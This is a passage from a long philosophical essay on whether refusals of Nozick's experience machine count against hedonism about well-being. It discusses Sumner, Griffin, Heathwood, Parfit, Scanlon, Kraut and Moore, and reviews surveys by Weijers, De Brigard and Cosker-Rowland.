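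Sumner gives a reason to doubt that such ideals are independent of well-being. He asks whether anyone would think so highly of honesty, integrity or the exercise of talent if they were convinced that it enriched nobody's life. He suspects that people value these things as ingredients of a rich and fulfilling life, or as ways of securing such lives for others. If so, the carpenter who calls the tank unworthy may be relying on a view about what makes lives go well, though not necessarily his own, since Sumner allows that a trait could be worth having because it benefits other people. A hedonist can also say that the carpenter has never asked himself what purpose his ideal serves.

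### One dimension of a life

Sumner also gives the most general version of the hedonist's reply. If a life of illusion can go well for someone and still be unworthy of a human being, he writes, then perhaps the lesson of the machine is that "welfare tracks only one dimension of the value of a life". The machine would then pose no problem for mental state theories, because they are only about welfare.

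Silverstein quotes the suggestion from Sumner's 1996 book, *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, and thinks it might change people's minds. Someone who first thinks the machine would be bad for her may find it less objectionable after considering the different kinds of value. She could then say that life in the tank is a poor sort of human life but would go quite well for her.

Sumner himself rejected the suggestion because of how people react when they discover a deception. He concluded that mental state theories are too "interior and solipsistic" to describe welfare adequately. Silverstein names Sumner among the critics of hedonism, so he isn't claiming Sumner's support.

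Sumner's discussion of shorter illusions is more helpful to the hedonist. He imagines machines that people could visit for an evening, like the holodeck in *Star Trek*, and thinks it would be excessively puritanical to say that reality is always better for us than illusion. Someone might happily spend Friday night in the holodeck but be appalled at the thought of living there. We would expect this if people object to the machine because they think it would be a contemptible way to spend a life, since they need not object to spending an evening that way. But a critic of hedonism can also explain it, because perhaps some contact with reality is good for people and the fun makes up for the small loss of going without it for a few hours.

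### Griffin's denial

In his 1986 book *Well-Being*, Griffin says he prefers authentic reactions to skilled acting. He considers moral and aesthetic reasons for this preference and says they are not his. In the same passage, he says he would want to remain his own master even if a personal despot could give him more desirable states of mind than he can give himself.

Silverstein replies that Griffin offers no argument for this denial, and that we should be wary of his confidence because it is so hard to isolate one kind of value. Sumner objects that a nobler life is also in one respect a better life to live, which makes the wording of the denial less decisive than it looks.

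Griffin's remark is still evidence. Silverstein wants people to reconsider the machine with the different kinds of value in mind, and he hopes they will then find it less objectionable. Griffin lists these kinds of value, so he had them in mind, and he still preferred reality for his own sake. If people finding the machine less objectionable after careful reflection supports hedonism, then people still objecting to it after such reflection should count against hedonism. But Griffin is one person, and his desire theory predicts his answer.

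Griffin adds that he would rather rule himself than have the despot rule him "at least so long as your record would not be much better than mine". He would therefore give up his independence for a large enough improvement in his experience. Sumner asks how much better the despot's record must be, and on what scale anyone could compare the two. Griffin's willingness to trade one for the other doesn't show that he regards both as parts of his own good, because people also trade their own good against other things. A woman may keep a promise when it takes up an afternoon and break it when keeping it would end her career, and nobody infers that keeping promises was part of her well-being.

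### How other values could colour a judgement

The reasons in the table most easily explain why people *refuse*. But Bramble takes Nozick's argument to rest instead on the judgement that plugging in would not be best for a person. To answer this argument, a hedonist has to say that the same concerns affect that judgement, so that someone who thinks the machine is wrong, ugly or meaningless ends up thinking it is bad for the person inside.

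Bramble lists this among several attempts to explain the judgement away. He asks their defenders three questions, which he works out for two of the other attempts. One is Silverstein's theory that people have learned from experience to want contact with reality. The other is an evolutionary explanation from Roger Crisp, who is also a hedonist. Crisp suggests that early humans who cared about honesty and genuineness were harder to deceive, and that those who thought accomplishment mattered in itself became better hunters and were rewarded by their group with food and status.

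Bramble asks how these desires and values would lead to the judgement. Even if people want contact with reality for the reasons Silverstein gives, it is unclear why they would come to feel that it is good for people in general, including strangers.

The same question applies to the reasons in the table, but there the hedonist can answer fairly simply that people confuse different meanings of "a bad life". The phrase can mean a wicked life, an ugly life, a wasted life or a life that goes badly for the person living it. Someone who is asked whether the machine would be bad for her may say yes if she thinks it would be bad in any of these ways. This probably happens sometimes. But if people were only confusing these meanings, they should change their minds once they understand the difference, and Griffin did not.

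Bramble also asks which judgements about well-being escape the influence. Everyone who thinks about well-being, including hedonists, has to rely on some of them. Silverstein relies on the judgement that happiness is good for a person, which he calls our most central intuition about well-being. But people also think happiness is good in general, apart from whom it is good for, so one could say that this judgement too comes from confusing two kinds of value. A hedonist who dismisses the judgement about the machine because people might be confused needs to explain why they are not equally confused about happiness. He might point out that someone with a toothache needs no ideals to see that it is bad for her. That is a good answer for pain, and perhaps for simple pleasures, but it does not show that nothing else is good for people.

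Bramble reports a strong intuition that plugging in would not be best, but he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake or that he values authenticity and accomplishment as Crisp describes. He asks how he came to have the intuition if those desires and values are supposed to produce it. His report is more interesting because he defends hedonism and would presumably be glad to be rid of the intuition.

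It counts against Silverstein's and Crisp's explanations more than against the reasons in the table. Bramble does not deny having a moral objection to the machine, or say that he finds life in a tank admirable and worthy of a human being. People can also misjudge what influences them, as when a man sincerely denies caring about status but judges his colleagues by their cars.

### Who has to show what

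How much a hedonist has to prove depends on what the critic is claiming. If the critic argues from people's refusals, the hedonist only has to describe another credible reason for refusing, and Silverstein has done that.

It is different if a woman understands the distinction between her own good and other kinds of value, considers the case carefully, and says that the machine would be worse *for her*. She could be mistaken, but so could anyone, in the same way, about any judgement of well-being, including those that hedonists rely on. The mere possibility of error is therefore not a good reason to dismiss her judgement. Silverstein claims only that other values weaken such judgements without eliminating their force, and his argument supports no more than that.

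To go further, a hedonist would have to show that her judgement depends on one of these concerns. The evidence would be that she changes her mind when the concern no longer applies and nothing else relevant has changed. Moral concerns are the easiest to test in this way, because one can release a person from her debts, guarantee that her patients recover, or have her plugged in by accident. If she still thinks the machine would be worse for her, moral concerns are a poor explanation of her judgement. The idea that life in the tank is unworthy of a human being is the hardest to test, because the changes that would remove this concern would also give her back real work and real friends. The hedonist's reply is therefore hardest both to refute and to establish when it appeals to this idea.

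## Whether a person's own good can be separated from what the person cares about

A hedonist might say that the carpenter refuses the tank because he finds it unworthy of a human being, not because it would be bad for him. This explanation assumes that his own good is distinct from his ideals. The hedonist cannot use hedonism to draw that distinction, because hedonism is the theory in dispute, so she needs grounds that someone who rejects it could also accept. The most familiar grounds are cases in which people knowingly give up their own good for something else.

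### The argument from self-sacrifice

In 1972 Richard Brandt identified a person's interest with what she would most want if she had the available information vividly in mind. Overvold (1980) objected in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* that this account makes self-sacrifice impossible. An act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, the person has to know what she is giving up, and some alternative has to be better for her. But a person who acts voluntarily does what she most wants to do, and if she also knows the facts, the account implies that no alternative would be better for her.

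Overvold's example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He owns almost nothing except a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. His sons finish their education and lead happy lives. Most people would say that the father gave up his own good for theirs, as Kawall's soldier did, but on the account that Overvold attacks, the father got the best life open to him.

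Someone might object that the father acted out of duty and did not really want to die. Overvold answers that he uses "want" broadly enough to cover any motive, including a sense of duty. Refusing to plug in shows what a person wants only in this broad sense. If the account were true, a woman who understood the machine and refused it would be choosing what was best for her, whatever her reasons, and the hedonist's reply would make no sense. So the father's case helps the hedonist, because anyone who thinks that he gave something up has to admit that a fully informed person can prefer what is worse for him.

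Brandt accepted Overvold's objection, and other critics turned it against desire theories in general. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, answers that it refutes only one version of them. On that version, the best life for a person is the one she prefers when she compares the whole lives open to her. Heathwood proposes instead to count all the desires she would have during each life and weigh those that are satisfied against those that are not, giving stronger desires more weight. The life with the best balance is best for her, even if she now prefers another.

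He fills in the father's story to show the difference. Had the father lived, he would have failed to pay for college, felt guilty at times, got over it, and gone on to a long and satisfying life. Living would have frustrated the one very strong desire that his death satisfied, but it would also have satisfied decades of other desires, so the overall balance could easily have been far better. The theory is therefore consistent with the father being better off alive, even though he foresaw all this and chose to die.

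Heathwood argues that a person can see clearly that one life would satisfy her desires better and still prefer the other. He points out that people do this when they avoid the dentist, and he thinks it need not be a weakness. He imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In one, she lives decadently and has a taste for decadence, while everyone else is miserable. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes. She will not care how the others are doing in either life. She chooses the toil because she is benevolent now.

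Alice is a harder case for Heathwood than the father and the Samaritan, who both give up future goods. She badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night but decides that it would be right to help at a soup kitchen instead. She stays all evening, so presumably that is what she most wants throughout, and a critic can conclude that Heathwood's theory cannot count her choice as a sacrifice. Heathwood replies that the critic is judging the evening at the disco by the desires Alice has at the soup kitchen. At the disco she would have wanted to hear the next song and to keep dancing with whoever she was dancing with, and those desires would have been satisfied. If the critic stipulates that she would have spent the whole time there wishing she were at the soup kitchen, Heathwood replies that it is no longer obvious that she gave anything up.

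On Heathwood's version of the desire theory, a woman's refusal to plug in is nearly irrelevant to her good. Her good in the tank depends on how far the desires she would have there come true. She would want the music she hears to continue, which it does, but she would also want the love of the friends she seems to have, and nobody loves her. Depending on how these add up, she might have a better balance of satisfied over frustrated desires inside the machine, even if it horrifies her now. A desire theorist who follows Heathwood therefore can't infer what is good for her from her choice any more than a hedonist can.

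In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* (2020), Heathwood describes an offer like Kawall's offer of a happier life away from home, except that nothing about the new life appeals to you until a pill gradually makes you want it. You would then satisfy far more desires than if you stayed. Heathwood suspects that very few people with decent lives would even consider it. If well-being depends only on the total of satisfied desires, people who refuse are turning down the better life for the sake of what they love now. If that conclusion seems wrong, their present attachments must affect what is good for them.

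In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) had already found another difficulty with adding up desires. Suppose someone gives you an endless supply of an addictive drug. Every morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for an injection, which you can always satisfy at once. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. You would rather not be an addict, but this wish is weaker than the craving, so the total of satisfied desires goes up. Parfit finds it implausible that you are better off. He suggests counting only "global" preferences, those about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. But the father's preference for dying is global too, so a desire theorist who follows Parfit still faces Overvold's objection and needs some other reason to exclude that preference.

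### Wanting things for a stranger

Parfit gives a reason to separate a person's own good from what the person cares about, using a case that involves no sacrifice. He imagines meeting a stranger who is believed to have a fatal disease, feeling sympathy, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Much later, when he has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. On a theory that counts every desire, the cure makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. Philosophers call this case the stranger on the train, though the train comes from an earlier passage of Parfit's book. According to Heathwood, the problem still has no generally accepted solution. His own way of counting desires does not solve it, because it also includes every desire, whatever the desire is about.

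The usual remedy is to count only some desires. Overvold counts a desire only if the thing desired could not happen at a given time unless the person existed then. Parfit considers the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. His example is a parent in exile who can never hear from his children. If the parent wants only that their lives go well, an avalanche that kills one of them is not bad for him. If he wants to have been a good parent, and his children's lives fail because of how he raised them, his own life has failed in a way he cared about, even though he never finds out.

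Suppose a doctor is considering the machine. The table shows which of her wishes would bear on her own good under each restriction.

| What the doctor wants | Overvold | Parfit's Success Theory |
|---|---|---|
| That a stranger she has forgotten recovers | No | No |
| That her patients recover, whoever treats them | No | No |
| That she herself heals them | Yes | Yes |
| To know how things really are | Yes | Yes |
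| To keep her own promises | Yes | Unclear |
| That after her death her children do well because of how she raised them | No | Yes |

Both restrictions count her wish to heal people herself, and her wish to know how things really are, as part of her own good. These wishes would still keep her out of the tank if Nozick's result machine took care of her patients. Parfit likewise says that, on the Success Theory, being deceived is bad for someone who strongly wants not to be, even if he never suspects it.

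But both restrictions have problems. Overvold's counts much of what looks like duty as self-interest. It includes the wish to keep one's own promises, since nobody can keep a promise without existing, and a soldier's wish to be the one who saves his comrades. Heathwood objects that both restrictions also exclude too much. Many people care about their team as deeply as about most things in their own lives, and a win seems to be good for a fan, although the desire is about the team. Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, found Overvold's restriction counterintuitive and gave up the desire theory altogether.

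Fulfilling a desire may not benefit someone even if the desire is about his own life. Parfit borrows an example from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which a man wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and supposes that the man could have made great progress in applied mathematics. His preference is entirely about his own life and he has all the facts, yet many people would say he has chosen badly for himself. Similarly, a hedonist can agree that the doctor's wish to know how things are is about the doctor's own life, but deny that fulfilling it benefits the doctor. The cases of the stranger and the father show that some things people want aren't part of their own good, but they don't show that contact with reality is one of those things.

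### Whether people need the line when they choose

In the third chapter of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon doubts that a person deciding how to live has much use for the distinction between their own good and what they care about. He accepts that some lives are better than others for the people who live them, and that pleasant experience and success in aims a person has good reason to pursue both make a difference. But people deciding what to do think about the experiences and the aims themselves. Someone asked why he listens to music may say that he enjoys it. If he added that lives with enjoyment in them are better, this would be true but strange, because it isn't what moves him. A scientist wants to solve her problem and doesn't first check whether solving it would add to her well-being.

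On Scanlon's view, the line between a person's well-being and the other things they care about can stay blurred without causing that person any trouble. The concept of well-being is more useful to someone else, such as a parent wondering what to do for a child.

An example of Heathwood's is close to what Scanlon would expect, though it seems at first to count against Scanlon's view. Choosing between several flights, Heathwood tried to find the one most in his interest, which is surely an ordinary use of the concept. He did this by collecting facts about the price, the departure time and the length of the layovers, and deciding which combination he preferred. Thinking about his interest did no more than prompt him to choose carefully. The flight is an easy case, however, because everything Heathwood cared about in it was plainly for his own benefit.

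People need the concept of well-being when they suspect they have given up too much. A woman who has nursed an ungrateful father for ten years may ask what *she* is getting out of it, which is a different question from whether the nursing is worthwhile. Scanlon could answer that she is thinking about her lost friendships, her health and the career she abandoned, and that these matter to her without her needing an idea of well-being. That may be right about most of her thinking. But she also groups these losses together and sets them against her father's needs, so she must have some rough idea of what counts as her own good.

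If Scanlon is even partly right, a refusal to plug in is unlikely to express a judgement about well-being. A woman who refuses might say that she would lose her sister, her work and any idea of what was going on. She would have decided without asking whether these were losses to her or losses of things she values for other reasons. If someone then asks her to separate the two, she may have to invent an answer, because the distinction played no part in her decision. This is as much a problem for a critic of hedonism who says she refused for her own good as for a hedonist who says she did not.

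### Using one's powers as part of faring well

Perfectionists who follow Aristotle would count the carpenter's ideal as part of his own good. Richard Kraut defended a view of this kind in *What Is Good and Why* (2007). Theunissen, in *Activity, Consciousness, Well-Being*, describes it as the view that living well crucially involves developing and exercising the characteristic human powers of thought, feeling and agency. On this view, the carpenter who refuses the tank because he thinks people are made for work and company is looking after his own interests.

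The lonely chess prodigy seemed to show that a life can have perfectionist value without going well for the person living it. A perfectionist like Kraut can reply that the prodigy uses her intellect but neglects her emotional and social powers, so perfectionism also implies that she is doing badly. This is a good reply, but it is harder to give for someone who develops every power and remains wretched.

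Lists of goods can also be long enough to cover most of the hedonist's alternative explanations. Parfit's examples of what might be on an objective list include moral goodness, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty, and his examples of bad things include deception and the loss of dignity. If all these belong on the list, people who refuse because the tank is undignified or because life in it would be morally empty are refusing for their own good. Hooker's list leaves out moral goodness and the appreciation of beauty, so on his list some of the same people would not be refusing for their own good. The explanation of their refusal would then depend on the list, even if their reasons stayed the same.

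Counting the refusal as prudential does not make it correct. In his Tanner Lectures, *Oysters and Experience Machines* (2017), Kraut still holds that a good life exercises mature cognitive, emotional and social powers over many years, but he now also holds that well-being consists entirely of experience. He rejects hedonism because he thinks pleasure is only one element of good experience. Someone looking at a stunning painting, for example, notices the colours, puzzles over the story and feels several emotions at once, and Kraut thinks the value of the experience depends on all of this.

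Kraut's argument begins with Aristotle's remark that nobody would envy a virtuous person who slept through his whole life. Aristotle concluded that living well must consist in activity, not just the possession of virtue. Kraut suspects that people don't envy the sleeper because he lacks conscious experience, and he makes the same point about knowledge, love and accomplishment. One could object that the sleeper also does nothing, so the example cannot show whether the missing activity or the missing experience matters. Nozick's machine separates the two by providing the experience without the activity, so people who want to know whether Kraut is right return to it.

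Kraut declines to say whether people should plug in, because it depends on their circumstances. For example, someone who wants to see deep-sea creatures that nobody has yet observed can do so only by exploring. But Kraut denies Nozick's claim that experience is a small part of well-being. A perfectionist who agrees with the later Kraut would tell the carpenter that he is right to care about using his powers but has not yet shown that the tank would be worse for him.

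### Doubts about "good for"

Some philosophers have thought that "good for a person" does not name a separate kind of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses challenges from both G. E. Moore and Scanlon, and Moore's is more fundamental. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore asked what "my own good" could mean. It might mean that the thing I have is good, or that it is good that I have it. He argued that in either case the thing or the having is mine, but its goodness isn't. If a friendship is good, it is good from everybody's point of view, and it has no further goodness that exists only for the friends.

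Thomas Hurka, in "'Good' and 'Good for'" (1987), argued that moral philosophers would do better without the phrase "good for", which conflates several ideas that they could state separately. Accordingly, the perfectionism he later defended is a theory of what is good in a human life, which he distinguishes from theories of well-being. Donald Regan, in "Why Am I My Brother's Keeper?" (2004), used Cain and Abel to object to "good for". People who believe in "good for" think that what is good for Abel gives Cain a reason to help. Regan asks why it should matter to Cain if the value is so thoroughly Abel's. If it matters to Cain because it is simply good that Abel has it, then Cain's reason comes from Moore's kind of goodness rather than from "good for".

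If Moore is right to reject the notion of "good for", a hedonist about well-being is left with the classical utilitarians' broader doctrine that pleasure is the only good thing. She could then no longer say that the carpenter is sensible to turn down the tank for the sake of honest work.

The critic also wants to say that the tank would be worse for the carpenter, but on Moore's view she can say only that a life in the tank contains less that is good. Regan offered a way to keep the phrase "good for". He proposed that a thing is good for Abel if it is good and occurs in Abel's life. The father in Overvold's case then makes a sacrifice, because he gives up many years that contain good things. But on this reading, anything good about how a person lives is good for that person. If honest work, courage and knowledge are good at all, they would all benefit the carpenter, and nobody could separate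 the perfectionist value of his life from his well-being.

Kraut takes nearly the opposite position. In *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011) he argued that things being good for someone gives people reasons to act, and that being good without qualification adds nothing. He would reply to Regan that Cain can see that Abel is in pain and that this is bad for Abel, and that it is hard to say what Cain would learn from being told that it is also bad absolutely. The father's case supports Kraut on one point. People understand at once, without any theory, that the father did something good that was bad for him. This is evidence that the distinction is real, but it comes from a case in which the loss is death.

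### How someone is going and how someone is doing

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, draws a different distinction, within well-being, between what is good for a person in itself and how people weigh gains and losses. Nozick's sympathisers assume that most people share an intuition against hedonism, while hedonists point to surveys in which answers vary with the version of the machine. Stevenson thinks both sides misunderstand people's answers. On his account, people are calculating what they would gain and lose in well-being, and how much of one thing they would accept for another, rather than reporting what is good in itself. People who agree about what is good can therefore still choose differently.

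Stevenson's master's thesis, *Playing the Hand You're Dealt* (2018), calls his two-part theory the poker-hand account. How a person is *going* depends on which states of affairs obtain, regardless of whether the person's own actions or outside factors brought them about. How a person is *doing* depends on whether the person is responding to their circumstances and actively making the best of them, whatever those circumstances are. A poker player can likewise be dealt poor cards and play them well. In a note to his article, Stevenson says that a strict objective list with no subjective experience on it can account only for going well, while a theory that lists only subjective goods can account only for doing well. He thinks an adequate theory needs both.

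People can disagree about how the distinction applies to the tank. The woman inside has written no novel and has no friends there, so in those respects things are going badly for her. Whether she is doing well is less clear, since she meets every difficulty she believes she has with energy and skill but cannot respond to her real circumstances. For a man with an incurable and painful illness, entering the machine might be the best way to respond to his bad circumstances, and someone who would never enter from a comfortable life might advise him to do it. Stevenson also objects that the experiments on the machine let people choose only the machine or reality, and not say that they were undecided. He hoped to test his explanation in later research.

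The pattern of answers doesn't show that people who refuse the machine are trading one part of their well-being against another. People who traded their own good against their ideals would also differ from one another, and would also change their minds when the alternative to the machine got worse. If the trade is within well-being, the refusals are prudential, and the hedonist's appeal to moral or aesthetic reasons is unnecessary.

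Stevenson's idea of doing well also raises doubts about separating a person's own good from what the person cares about. On this idea, a prisoner who keeps his mind active through years of solitary confinement is doing well. A hedonist can say that people admire the prisoner for this, but that admiring how someone copes is different from thinking him well off. Stevenson needs keeping his mind active to benefit the prisoner, and whether it does depends on the same question as the carpenter's ideal.

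### What a blurred line costs each side

A toothache is clearly bad for the person who has it, and the stranger's recovery clearly does nothing for Parfit. If the line between what belongs to a person's good and what does not is blurred, contact with reality and the use of one's abilities are probably borderline cases, because the restrictions and the lists of goods disagree most about such things.

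If there is no sharp line between a person's own good and the other things he cares about, the hedonist can't dismiss every refusal as non-prudential. She can still do so when a man stays out of the tank to repay his sister, because his debt to her is clearly distinct from his own good. She can't do so when a carpenter refuses because of his ideal of honest work, since placing that ideal outside his own good would assume a sharp line. The critic faces the same difficulty if she says the carpenter refused because the tank would be bad *for him*.

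Suppose it is indefinite whether contact with reality is part of a person's good, and this is a fact about well-being and not just a gap in what people know. Then hedonism is too precise to be right, because it counts only pleasure and pain and so definitely excludes contact with reality. A critic who only wanted to deny that hedonism is the correct theory would have gained something, but one who wanted to prove that reality is good for people would have failed, because her list of goods definitely includes it and is too precise as well.

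If the line between a person's own good and what he cares about seems blurred only because we know too little, hedonism may still be true, and learning more about the carpenter's reasons could help. But it wouldn't be enough for him to say that a person ought to do real work, because a hedonist can take this as an ideal and a perfectionist can take it as a claim about well-being. He would have to say whether he thinks he would be worse off without real work, and he may never have considered that.

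## Surveys that ask people about the machine and why they answer as they do

Several philosophers have asked people whether they would enter the experience machine and why. Most wanted to know whether people prefer reality itself or only dislike some incidental detail of Nozick's story. The surveys also offer some evidence about whether people refuse because they think the machine would be bad for them, although only some surveys asked about that directly.

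### The reasons people give

For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave questionnaires to four classes of first-year students, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven versions of the case, chose between the machine and reality, and briefly justified the choice. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 preferred reality and 13 (16%) preferred the machine. The philosophy students did not differ significantly from the marketing students.

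Weijers then sorted the justifications. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused showed "imaginative resistance", meaning they rejected part of the story. Some doubted, for example, that the machine would work, although Nozick stipulates that it does. Another 10% showed "overactive imagination", adding frightening details to the story, and 9% disliked having to come out every two years. Eight of the 66 gave no informative reason.

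Some students said that they had responsibilities to others. The encyclopedia quotes one such answer without reporting how common they were, and counts it as imaginative resistance because Nozick lets everyone else plug in too. That seems too strict, since a student can accept the whole story and still have duties to particular people.

The encyclopedia objects to another of these classifications. Weijers took answers such as "scary or unnatural" as signs of an overactive imagination, but one of Nozick's reasons for staying out of the machine was that it offers only a man-made world. "Unnatural" could also mean that life in a tank is unworthy of a human being, which a hedonist would call a non-prudential reason.

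Weijers wanted to find out who had accepted the story, so his categories don't separate people who were thinking of their own good from people who were thinking of something else. A student who writes that nothing in the machine would be real has followed the instructions, but nobody can tell from this answer whether he thinks he would be worse off in the machine or thinks that people ought to live in the real world.

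Guido Löhr (2018) tested whether philosophers respond to the machine more reliably than other people and found little difference. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople either rejected part of the story or added to it, and the philosophers were only slightly more consistent from one version to the next. One philosopher wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Another could not ignore "the dependents", and a third said his or her girlfriend would be sad.

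Only the last of these answers is clearly about someone else's good. The philosopher with the husband and son may mean that she has duties to them, or that a life without them would be bad for her, however pleasant it seemed. She may also mean that she can't set them aside as the survey requires. A hedonist would prefer the first reading and a critic of hedonism the second, but she probably had no reason to choose between them when she wrote her answer.

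Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, takes answers like these as evidence that moral concerns distort people's judgements about the machine. But a woman who mentions her son when explaining her refusal might have refused even if she had no children.

### How far to trust an explanation given afterwards

People often explain a choice without knowing what caused it. Weijers accepts that some of his students may have made up a reason to fit a gut reaction. He suggests that people who had a good reason but could not put it into words may somewhat offset those who invented one. This suggestion is weak, since there is no particular reason why the two errors should be the same size.

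*Deconstructive Replication* (Weijers and Unger 2017) proposes a better method, which treats people's explanations as suggestions about what to change in the next version of the case. If people complain about coming out every two years, the researcher removes the breaks, leaves everything else alone and asks a new group. If many more people now accept the machine, the complaint was probably sincere and important, but if the answers stay the same, the breaks were not the reason people refused.

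Weijers and Unger sort answers into nine categories, including "reasonable resistance". Their example is someone who doesn't want to force her family to plug in too. This improves on treating every mention of family as a failure to follow the story. They also think two independent people should do the sorting, and that researchers should not sort the answers to their own surveys.

A researcher could use the same method to test appeals to responsibility, by removing the husband and son from the scenario and seeing how many people still refuse. If most do, their duties were not the main reason, even if they said they were. But people without families also have less to lose by plugging in, so a change in the answers would be harder to interpret than with the two-year breaks.

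### Asking people what they would do

Nozick's question, "Should you plug into this machine for life?", is about what to do, all things considered, so some of the 84% of Weijers's students who refused may have thought the machine would be good for them.

Hindriks and Douven (2018) also offered people a machine that produces only pleasant experiences, and 29% accepted. When they offered a pill instead, 53% accepted. They chose the pill because it is less artificial and less disruptive than a machine, but it also changes what people give up. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the pill changes how a person feels without giving her false beliefs. Her friends remain real, and she can still pick up her children from school. The higher acceptance could mean that people want contact with reality for its own sake, that they don't want to leave their families, or only that they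 dislike the idea of being attached to electrodes.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed Nozick's question in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* He had students imagine being told that they had spent their lives in a machine because somebody had connected the wrong person. They could "remain connected to this machine", with no memory of being told, or "go back to your real life". He gave each group of 24 students a different description of the real life.

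De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine and could either stay or return to reality. Only three of the 24 who would have returned to a maximum-security prison chose reality, compared with half of those whose real self was a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In another group, told only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, 59% stayed in the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine with the 13% who choose reality in De Brigard's version, but that 13% comes only from the prison group.

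Most people evidently don't think reality is worth every sacrifice, but critics of hedonism need not claim that it is. The Monaco result is more surprising, because half the students stayed in the machine even though the real life on offer sounded very pleasant. Weijers's *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* argues that "status quo bias", an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, best explains why people refuse Nozick's machine.

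The McConnell Center (2022) notes that De Brigard's version removes the worry about abandoning people in the real world. But his version introduces a similar worry about the people in the machine. A man who has just learned that his wife and daughter are simulated may still feel that he can't leave them. Basil Smith (2011), in *Can We Test the Experience Machine?*, objected that De Brigard's students would lose their relationships by going back, whereas Nozick's readers would lose theirs by plugging in. When Smith put a similar case to a broader group in two countries, with more emphasis on having to start again, 71% said they would stay in the machine.

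De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that risk aversion may influence people's decisions. A woman who refuses to enter because she fears the machine will fail has a prudential reason, since she is thinking of her own good. But she may agree with hedonists about what that good is and doubt only that the machine will deliver it. In that case, her refusal is not evidence against hedonism.

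The answers can show that people's preferences depend on what the real life is like and on what they would be leaving. But none of these offers includes an instruction to consider only one's own good, so we can't tell from the answers how many people thought the machine was worse *for them*.

### What is best for Boris

Weijers did ask about a person's own good, in a case about a stranger named Boris. Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Participants imagine that they have tried a machine and found life there "vastly more enjoyable and varied".

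Weijers told respondents to ignore the effects on Boris's family, friends, dependants and society, and to assume that the machines always work perfectly. He then asked, "what is the best thing for Boris to do for himself in this situation?" This time 42 of the 77 respondents (54.5%) chose the machine.

Weijers changed much more than the question, so his result doesn't establish that a majority think the machine is good for people and that most refuse Nozick's version only for other reasons. His participants decide for a stranger instead of themselves. The stranger, Boris, has spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, so he isn't leaving the only life he has known. Participants also learn that he has been much happier in the machine, while readers of Nozick's case have to imagine what they would enjoy. Any of these changes could have made the machine more attractive, even if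 the wording of the question had no effect.

In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) used intermediate versions of the story to divide the difference of about 40 percentage points into steps, which helps a little to explain it. Acceptance rose by 16 points when he cleaned up Nozick's story but still asked people about themselves, by 12 more when they decided for a stranger, and by another 12 when the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine.

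None of these steps separately tests the wording about a person's own good. The first comes closest, but Weijers describes it as reducing irrelevant factors, in the plural, and if several changes were made together, their separate effects can't be known. The steps for the stranger and his divided life are useful, and together they account for more than half of the difference, but neither has much to do with whether people set aside their moral or aesthetic concerns.

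The last step is also less certain than the size of the difference suggests. Weijers ran an earlier version in 2011, with slightly different wording about the freedom a person has in the machine. In that version, 75 of 124 participants chose the machine for a stranger with a divided life, and 45 of 93 chose it for a stranger without one. The 12-point difference narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance, even though Weijers used the more lenient form of the test, which assumes the effect could go in only one direction.

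The wording of the question may affect people's answers. Buscicchi describes three experiments by Jay Van Bavel and colleagues, in which participants judged the same actions either morally or by how practical or pleasant they were. The moral judgements were faster, more extreme and more often about what everyone should do. Participants could switch from one way of judging to the other within seconds. Buscicchi thinks that people's quick and strong reactions to the machine look more like moral judgements, though he gives no timings for those reactions.

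If people can switch so easily, a clear question about what is best for Boris may get them to think about his own good. That wouldn't mean they judge as a hedonist would. In Weijers's survey, 35 of the 77 participants still chose reality, although Boris had been much less happy there. Those 35 answers are better evidence against hedonism than the 66 refusals of Nozick's machine, because Weijers asked about the right kind of value and told participants to disregard everyone else, though some may not have followed that instruction.

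The 42 who chose the machine weren't necessarily hedonists either. Someone can think that contact with reality is good for Boris and that a great deal of pleasure is even better for him. Rach Cosker-Rowland calls this view "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism" in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) and thinks it also fits De Brigard's results, since far more people stayed in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco. The paper, which other writers cite under the name Rowland, gives 82 as the number of participants in the Boris survey but accepts the percentage.

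This explanation works well for the prison but less well for Monaco. The real life there also offers a great deal of pleasure, so people who value reality should mostly go back, but half did not. They may have doubted that they would enjoy being a rich artist, or they may have wanted to keep the life they knew. Together, the results can be explained without assuming that many people are hedonists, but they don't show that people hold Cosker-Rowland's alternative either.

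Weijers concluded cautiously that the Boris case gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. That seems right if we only count how many people gave each answer. But a hedonist can no longer object that people weren't asked about Boris's own good. She has to say that the 35 who chose reality were wrong about what was best for him or were answering some other question.

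### When both lives are equally happy

Cosker-Rowland removed the difference in pleasure from the case and surveyed 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Boris has again lived half his life in a machine, but his most enjoyable experiences were split evenly between the machine and reality. He knows that he will be equally happy whether he chooses the machine or reality. The two lives will be equally long, and the machine will not break.

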